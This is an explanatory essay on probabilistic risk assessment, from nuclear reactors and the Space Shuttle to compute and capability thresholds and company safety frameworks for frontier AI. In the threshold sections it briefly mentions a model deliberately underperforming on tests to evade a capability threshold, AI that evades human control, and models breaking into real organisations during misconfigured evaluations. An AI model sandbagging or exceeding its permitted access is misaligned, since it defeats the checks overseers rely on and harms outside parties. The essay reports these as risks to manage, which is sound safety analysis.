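When identical pumps fail from a shared cause, a third adds almost no protection. A pump of a different design, serviced by different people, would help much more, but the single-failure criterion gives designers no reason to prefer it.

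The result depends heavily on the share of failures with a common cause. It rises from about one in 1,700 to about one in 480 when that share rises from one-twentieth to one-fifth. Engineers would need thousands of tests to measure the share directly, because in the example a common-cause failure occurs only once in 1,000 demands.

Early analysts badly underestimated failures from shared causes. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes decades of frustrating attempts to estimate accident probabilities. In 1953, the head of statistics at Hanford's contractor, General Electric, proposed combining the probabilities of small malfunctions, but the company found within eight months that it could not get realistic results. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields. In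 the mid-1960s, another contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The lower figure implies an average wait of about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission recognised that the estimates left out much of the danger from shared causes and did not publish them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1970, the AEC also had an unpublished study of how much damage a large accident could do. The results were alarming, and the AEC had no credible estimates of how likely such an accident was. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the study, the AEC refused but promised a new one. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the new study, which took three years, 70 person-years and about $4 million. Congress replaced the AEC with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before the study was finished. The NRC's *Reactor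 Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full PRA of nuclear power plants.

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. They expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident they reported had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year and would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards. They put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. In the summary, they described 100 reactors as about as likely as meteors to kill 1,000 people, but this comparison left out later deaths from cancer.

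The NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed fault trees and event trees but found the study's error ranges "greatly understated". They blamed scarce data, faulty statistics and poor treatment of failures with a shared cause. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, because some errors raised it and others lowered it. For example, the study raised the estimate by not accounting for operators who improvise during an accident, as those at Browns Ferry had done. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but said that nobody could measure whether they were.

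EPRI, the nuclear industry's research institute, had also reviewed the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the risk estimates were most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, less than four times too low. But it also judged the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13, so critics and defenders agreed that the study's estimates were less precise than reported.

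Too narrow an error range can make a risk look smaller even when the middle estimate is right. In an example from a later NRC guide to PRA, an analyst is 90% sure that the yearly chance of core damage lies between one in a million and one in 10,000. The middle estimate is one in 100,000, but the average is 2.7 times as high, because the largest values in the range contribute most to it. By the same calculation, a middle estimate of one in 20,000 gives an average of about one in 12,000 if the range extends by a factor of five each way, and about one in 3,800 if it extends by a factor of 20.

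In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. Newspapers reported that the regulator had disowned its own safety study.

### Small leaks and Three Mile Island

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the most dramatic of the design-basis accidents. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought. A large break lowers the pressure quickly, so low-pressure pumps can flood the core, but after a small leak the pressure stays high and the operators need high-pressure pumps. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities still did not reflect these findings.

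On 28 March 1979, the normal cooling pumps failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance problem. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

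Rasmussen's team had identified the kinds of leak and mistake that occurred, and had expected containment to hold in such a case. They had not predicted this exact sequence, and neither of the two reactors they had studied was of the same make as this one. The accident showed that the study had found a weakness that the regulator's list of accidents had led people to neglect, but one accident in a broad category doesn't validate a study of thousands of sequences.

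### Estimates against the accident record

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares calculated risks with what has happened at reactors worldwide. It counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. Even a cautious estimate of one event per 10,000 reactor-years implies only about one event over that period. The table shows the probability of at least three independent events in 15,000 reactor-years at various rates.

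| True rate per reactor-year | Expected events | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

Three events are compatible with an average rate of one in 10,000 over the whole period, but almost impossible to reconcile with one in 100,000. The evidence against the Rasmussen estimate of one in 20,000 is weaker, because one of the events was at Chernobyl, whose Soviet reactor design the study did not cover. If Chernobyl is excluded but the number of reactor-years is kept the same, the chance of two or more events at the Rasmussen rate is 17%.

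One tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence, and counting them as three events makes the mismatch look worse. But an analyst who had assumed that neighbouring reactors fail independently would have made the same mistake as one who ignores shared causes of pump failures.

According to the NRC's guide, a single accident rate makes sense only if all the plants are interchangeable. But plants differ in design and operation, and their owners have improved them after accidents and after PRAs. Lewis and colleagues give an example from the Rasmussen study, whose analysts traced the largest share of one reactor type's core-melt risk to a valve problem. By 1978 the problem had already been dealt with at those reactors. An average over several decades therefore partly describes plants as they used to be.

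This objection is sound, but it may cast as much doubt on the calculated figure as on the observed one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some experts consider every reactor so distinctive that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant. The NRC's guide also says that PRAs don't predict the future, and that an accident of a supposedly unlikely kind doesn't prove a PRA wrong. That is true of a single accident, but if no number of accidents could count against an estimate, a regulator would have little reason to use it.

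The comparison of accident counts also leaves out the size of the losses. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* finds that PRA predicts few very large losses, whereas the recorded losses have a heavy tail. PRA may therefore be least reliable for the accidents with the largest losses.

### The Space Shuttle

The US space agency, NASA, tried fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them because the estimates they produced were so uncertain. In January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000, with engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower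 ones. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Simply counting past failures would have given a better estimate than the managers' own. The launch range's safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters, had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fair for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below one in 100 but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

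Feynman made a similar calculation for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman allowed for at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so the chance of a surprise was at least one in 500 per engine per flight. Managers claimed one in 100,000, while NASA's own engineers estimated one in 300.

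NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% if the risk per flight had been one in 100, and about one in a million if the risk had been one in 100,000.

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts used a PRA to estimate the risk at earlier stages, putting it at roughly one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. By that estimate, the chance of completing all 24 successful flights before *Challenger* was only 8%. The flight record is too short to confirm or refute this, because by the rule of three, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in eight. The analysts also knew how both Shuttles had been lost, so their result does not show that a PRA in 1981 would have found the same dangers. They concluded that the risk hardly changed over the first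 25 flights and fell mainly after the two accidents, when engineers corrected the faults that had caused them.

### How NASA weakened its own rules

NASA also had fixed rules, but it reinterpreted them when they became inconvenient. To certify an aircraft engine, the Federal Aviation Administration requires two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time allowed in service. NASA seems to have started with this rule, then applied it to separate parts instead of whole engines. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Finally, it decided that a cracked blade was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, a definition under which no engine had failed.

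The rubber booster seals whose failure caused the *Challenger* accident had a similar history. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. A test had shown that a seal failed when the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value. A rule grounding the Shuttle after any unexplained erosion would have required no estimate of the damage, though it would have delayed many flights. The rule would have worked only if managers had been unable to redefine erosion as normal.

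### Risk matrices

Organisations that have no time for a fault tree often use a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Staff place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour sets the hazard's priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rank hazards less accurately than chance.

Suppose a matrix divides probability at 50% and loss at $5 million. A hazard is red if it is above both dividing points, green if it is below both, and yellow otherwise. The hazards in the table follow a pattern Cox used, in which more likely hazards cause smaller losses.

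| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $1 million | Yellow | $0.65 million |
| B | 45% | $3 million | Green | $1.35 million |
| C | 35% | $4 million | Green | $1.40 million |
| D | 5% | $7 million | Yellow | $0.35 million |

Each green hazard has a larger expected loss than either yellow one. A manager who deals with the yellow hazards first ranks every green-yellow pair wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly on average.

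The reversal occurs only when more probable hazards are less harmful, which is common because large accidents are usually rarer than small ones. A matrix does better when the most probable hazards are also the most harmful. Adding cells reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

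A matrix is especially poor for catastrophes because its highest severity category has no upper limit. If the AI team used this matrix, a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss would be rated yellow, the same as hazard D, despite an expected loss of $100 million. The team could avoid this mistake in seconds by multiplying its rough estimates of probability and loss.

### Risk-informed regulation

After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the industry extended PRA to fires, earthquakes, floods and human error. The models also helped change the rules. Rasmussen's team had identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to prepare for it. A 1990 study of five plants, using more than 15 years of new data, got results similar to Rasmussen's but with somewhat lower risks.

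In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach", meaning its fixed rules. Under this combination, known as risk-informed regulation, regulators use PRA to find weak points and judge which rules are too strict or too lax, while keeping the fixed rules as a backstop. Each method compensates for a fault in the other. The single-failure criterion applies equally to a trivial pump and a vital one, but analysts can use PRA to distinguish them. However, Lewis and colleagues pointed out that no fault tree can be proved complete, and a containment building may still protect people from an accident that the analysts never imagined. The combination was also practical, since the NRC could not quickly replace the many regulations built around fixed requirements.

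A 1998 NRC guide to licence changes combines fixed rules with calculated risk. Suppose a plant's operator wants to take one of the two pumps in the earlier example out of service for an extra 1% of the year, or nearly four days. The plant needs the pumps once in ten years on average, and if they fail, another safeguard prevents core damage nine times in ten. During the extra maintenance, the plant depends on one pump with a one-in-100 chance of failure instead of a pair with a chance of about one in 1,000. This raises the yearly chance of core damage by about 0.9 in a million, and the NRC treats any increase under one in a million as very small. An extra 2% of the year would add about 1.8 in a million, which the NRC would normally consider only if the plant's total risk was below one in 10,000. In either case, the operator must also show that the change preserves defence in depth and adequate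 safety margins, however small the calculated increase in risk.

The NRC is now revising the balance between models and rules. A 2019 law required it to write a risk-informed framework for new types of reactor, and it proposed one in October 2024. The proposal would give probabilistic analysis a larger role in choosing which accidents a design must withstand, but would still require defence in depth. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due in November 2026, and an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Reviewers will have less time to check an applicant's PRA, and new designs have less operating experience to support its estimates. Both strengthen the case for safeguards that don't depend on the PRA.

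### What made the calculations possible

Rasmussen's team had no commercial core melts to study, but they had records of how often pumps, pipes and valves failed, estimates of how often operators and maintenance staff made mistakes, and more than 20 years of work on possible reactor accidents. A very large release of radioactivity was physically possible only if the fuel melted, so the analysts could start from that event and work backward.

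Even with these advantages, General Electric tried for more than a decade before admitting in 1964 that it had not produced a working model. US plants of the type Rasmussen studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years by 1975, compared with more than 10,000 reactor-years worldwide by 2012. Power plants also stay in service for decades, so analysts can keep correcting a model as parts wear out and records grow.

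Engineers usually design an engine from the bottom up, testing the materials and then each component before they assemble the whole. NASA designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once, with relatively little testing of its parts. When the turbine blades cracked, engineers could not easily tell whether the cause was a flaw in the metal, the surrounding oxygen, heat or vibration, and finding out by testing complete engines was extremely expensive.

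## Compute and capability thresholds as rules for AI

Nuclear regulators relied on fixed rules for decades before they had usable risk calculations. Rules for advanced AI are mostly still at that stage, and the main ones are thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply to a model. A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards apply when a model reaches that level or the developer cannot show that it falls short. Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds, while AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds for themselves.

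### One number as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. An A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so about 5,300 A100s would need ten weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations.

*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold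 ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and requires large developers above it to publish a safety framework.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of these rules. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can easily estimate the amount of computation before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a company that rents out the chips could check it. Training on this scale also costs so much that the rule mostly doesn't apply to small firms.

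Heim and Koessler recommend the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests should then determine which safeguards each model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". At this stage, a false alarm leads to some testing and paperwork, but a miss can leave a dangerous model unexamined. The *C*/*H* rule therefore favours a low threshold.

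The European version also allows for corrections. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it (European Commission guidelines, 2025, reproduced by PPC Land, 2025). California's version has no comparable way to add a model below 10²⁶.

Neither threshold came from a calculation of harm. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no policy has justified its choice, and Heim and Koessler admit that the right level is highly uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10²⁵ as roughly the level of the most advanced models at the time, 10²⁶ as above it, and 10²⁴ as the most cautious choice but possibly a needless burden. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing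 about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer's runs would grow from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 20 months.

### How well training compute tracks capability

Hooker, who then headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that the link between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed number. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers (parameters) that easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But parameters are not the same as compute. A standard approximation is

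training operations = 6 × parameters × words or word-pieces of training text.

Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7 × 10²³ operations, and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, using 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama-3 8B, the better model, therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, a much smaller gap than the 22-fold difference in parameters. The example still supports Hooker's argument, because a compute threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one.

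More recent models strengthen her case. The table uses figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), though those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
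| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

By these figures, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Yet METR measured a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, a sixtyfold increase.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance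 with only $20 million of pre-training. That reduction could bring a model from 5 × 10²⁵ operations down to about 5 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold, without making it less dangerous.

Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate and expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because companies would soon be spending as much on post-training as on pre-training. The link between compute and capability may therefore recover somewhat. But GPT-5 would still have been below California's threshold, though it was OpenAI's most capable model at release. OpenAI could remain subject to the law through its other models, because many of the duties fall on the developer, but a rule meant to identify the most advanced models should not depend on what else their developer has built.

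Developers also increase a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or trying many solutions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the main threshold rules counts this computation. The paper suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that it could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model comparable abilities for much less compute.

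The number of models above the compute thresholds is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. If reviewing each model took one official four months, 165 reviews would take 55 person-years. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

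It is also unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models need less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but it may need to be raised if models just above it turn out to be fairly harmless. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, combined with an index of several measures. This would control the regulator's workload, but it would cover the same percentage whether all of that year's models were dangerous or none were. Developers would also find it harder to tell in advance whether a planned model would qualify.

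Both sides accept that compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs. As a first filter, the European threshold still catches most of the leading developers' models, though it also produces many false alarms. The Californian threshold is harder to defend because, as training methods improve, the strongest models can fall below it.

### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes dangerous abilities and the safeguards required for them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at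 the Critical level also need them during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) matched capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and adds early-warning tests with lower alert thresholds, so that the company has time to prepare before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

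| Framework | Dangers with a threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automation of AI research |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automation of AI research; AI that evades human control |

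A capability threshold is more directly related to harm than a compute threshold is, but applying one takes more judgement. A company can check a compute threshold by counting operations, but to find out whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, it must design tests, recruit people and interpret the results. Ideally, it would also base the capability threshold on an acceptable amount of expected harm, which would require a quantitative risk model.

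### Claude Opus 4 in three questions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. The decision fits a fast-and-frugal tree:

1. Do the tests rule out that the model needs ASL-4 safeguards, the next level up? If no, Anthropic holds it back until those safeguards are ready, and the questions stop.
2. If yes, do the tests rule out that the model needs ASL-3 safeguards? If yes, Anthropic releases it with ASL-2 safeguards, and the questions stop.
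3. If no, are the ASL-3 safeguards ready? If yes, Anthropic releases the model with them; if no, it holds the model back.

Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4 but could not rule out ASL-3. In one test, people tried to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, so the true differences could be considerably larger or smaller. The assessment of Claude Sonnet 4 ended at the tree's second question, and the model went on sale the same day as Claude Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards. The assessment of Claude Opus 4 continued to the third question, and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

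The question in the tree is whether tests can rule out a danger. A company could instead ask whether tests have proved the danger, and the two questions give different answers whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company tests 100 models, ten of which are above the threshold.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the line | 1 | 60 |
| Unclear | 5 | 28 |
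| Clearly above the line | 4 | 2 |

A company that adds safeguards only to models clearly above the line misses six dangerous models and raises two false alarms. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule the danger out misses one and raises 30. The second rule prevents five misses but adds 28 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is easily that bad when it involves weapons that could kill thousands of people.

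The frameworks do not specify how unlikely a danger must be before a company may call it ruled out. If the limit is 5%, a common standard in science, the cut-off formula from the chest-pain example implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The earlier cut-off for a $10 billion harm and $30 million safeguards was 0.3%, so a company that ruled out that harm at 5% would be far too lax. The rule also gives no protection against a dangerous model that the test wrongly clears, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly when tested.

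### The precautionary classifications

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that it had put safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with the weapons covered by the threshold, so most customers would hardly notice them. False alarms are tolerable when the safeguards they trigger cause so little disruption.

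OpenAI followed the same rule that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical weapons without definitive evidence that it was. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the precaution to cyberattacks when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in that category.

The next case concerned the higher threshold, Critical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small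 group of testers.

OpenAI's own later judgement confirmed the August warning. If the company had waited for proof, its staff could have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. The case also shows that a model can be released even after crossing the highest threshold, because the framework calls for a halt at Critical only until safeguards are adequate, and the company's leadership decides when they are.

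### Thresholds that companies can revise

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. Under the new version, Anthropic relies more on published safety plans and reports about its models' risks, but it still uses capability thresholds. In June 2026, for example, it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

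Anthropic changed the last exit of the tree. Whether the company held a model back used to depend only on whether its safeguards were ready, but now it also depends on competitors' progress. That progress is relevant to whether a pause would help the world, but not to whether the model is dangerous.

Anthropic explained its reasons at length, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) documents other companies changing their frameworks with less explanation. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no multiple. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking scores exceeded them, and in August it left the thresholds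 out of the final version. An AI company can rewrite its threshold because, unlike a regulated bank looking for ways around a ratio, it sets the limit itself.

Some revisions are improvements, since a company should replace a test it learns is poor. Readers can tell whether a revision improves or weakens the rule only if the company explains the change, preferably before it has a model near the threshold.

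Several frameworks also let a company judge its safeguards by comparison with its rivals'. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that helps criminals, a second such model may add little risk. But suppose two companies each sell one, and either model alone would give criminals all the help they need. Each company can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would achieve almost nothing, although the danger would be removed if both did so. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards throughout the industry.

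### Testing the case for thresholds

Supporters of thresholds can argue that they are fast and clear, need few staff, and make public checks possible. The record best supports the argument about speed. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they had settled what their models could do, a question that a full risk estimate would have had to address. They could act early because they had already prepared the safeguards.

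Ten of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined score at least 50% on how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But all 12 score below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and many rely on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.

Compute thresholds do reduce the number of staff needed, at least until too many models pass them. Capability thresholds need experts, trials with human participants and repeated tests as models change. Answering the three questions about Claude Opus 4 took much longer than the seconds needed to ask them.

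The public also has limited means of checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders had to estimate the training compute of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and an estimate close to a threshold cannot show which side the model is on. For capabilities, they mostly see the results a company chooses to publish. None of the 12 frameworks includes a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

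Tests can also become too easy. Once nearly every new model gets top marks, a high score no longer separates a dangerous model from one that is capable but safe. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for the AI-research threshold, so the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In the invented example, if only ten of the 90 safe models still scored clearly below the line, the "cannot rule out" rule would raise 80 false alarms. The rule would still be cautious, but it would hardly distinguish between models, and the company would face growing pressure to relax it.

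The companies also define the same danger differently. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models to what is widely available now. If rivals release more dangerous models, Google DeepMind's baseline rises but OpenAI's does not. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies assess it correctly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so some disagreement is to be expected. Definitions of training compute also differ. The European rules count post-training and the computation used to generate training data, but Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

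The lists of dangers also have gaps. A model that was exceptionally good at manipulating people could reach a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework but would reach none in the other two. Nine of the 12 frameworks score zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other three score no more than 10%. Most thresholds for cyberattacks concern a model that helps an attacker after release. But in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured safety evaluations, a kind of accident that a release decision comes too late to prevent.

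### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, current or former staff of the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The best score was 34% and the median 18%.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
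| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe practices that older industries developed over decades. What AI companies have already promised is a more useful standard. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, which includes internal audits and board oversight. Companies could copy these practices from banks and power stations without solving any scientific problem.

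The rankings are less reliable than the general result. Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also looked at research and other conduct. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for a policy it has since replaced.

The grades measure what companies promise in writing. A company can score well on having a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model reaches it. It can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework called for. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which gives large developers a reason to keep their commitments but also a reason to promise less, since vague commitments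 are harder to violate.

### No record of outcomes

No outcome data yet show whether any of these thresholds is in the right place. Companies have added extra safeguards to the few models they have treated as dangerous, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless all along. There are also very few such models. Even ten flagged models without a disaster would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster rate as high as 26% per model.

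When companies classify a model as above a threshold as a precaution, they could keep testing it and publish whether it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI reached a conclusion about Astra within a month. If every developer tested and published in this way, outsiders could begin to estimate the share of false alarms. To find misses, someone would also have to test models that the companies had cleared, preferably without knowing how the companies had classified them.

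## Quantitative risk models for AI

A company can use a capability threshold to check whether an AI model has reached a set level of capability, but not to estimate how much harm to expect from the model or how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate both with risk models similar to those used for nuclear plants.

### The case for estimating harm

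Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a dangerous capability is only a source of risk. For example, an AI system's skill at writing malicious software leads to losses only if somebody wants to use it, chooses a target and gets past the target's defences. Two capabilities that are tolerable separately can also be dangerous together, and a company that compares each one with a separate threshold would miss that danger.

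A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong. If a company predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cybercrime and yearly losses hardly change, reviewers know that the model is wrong and can look for the mistake. A prediction of a "significant" rise is too vague to check this way. Experts who disagree about the total can compare their estimates one factor at a time to find out why.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, calls for developers to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, the code does not define the state of the art, and the field has not agreed on what it is.

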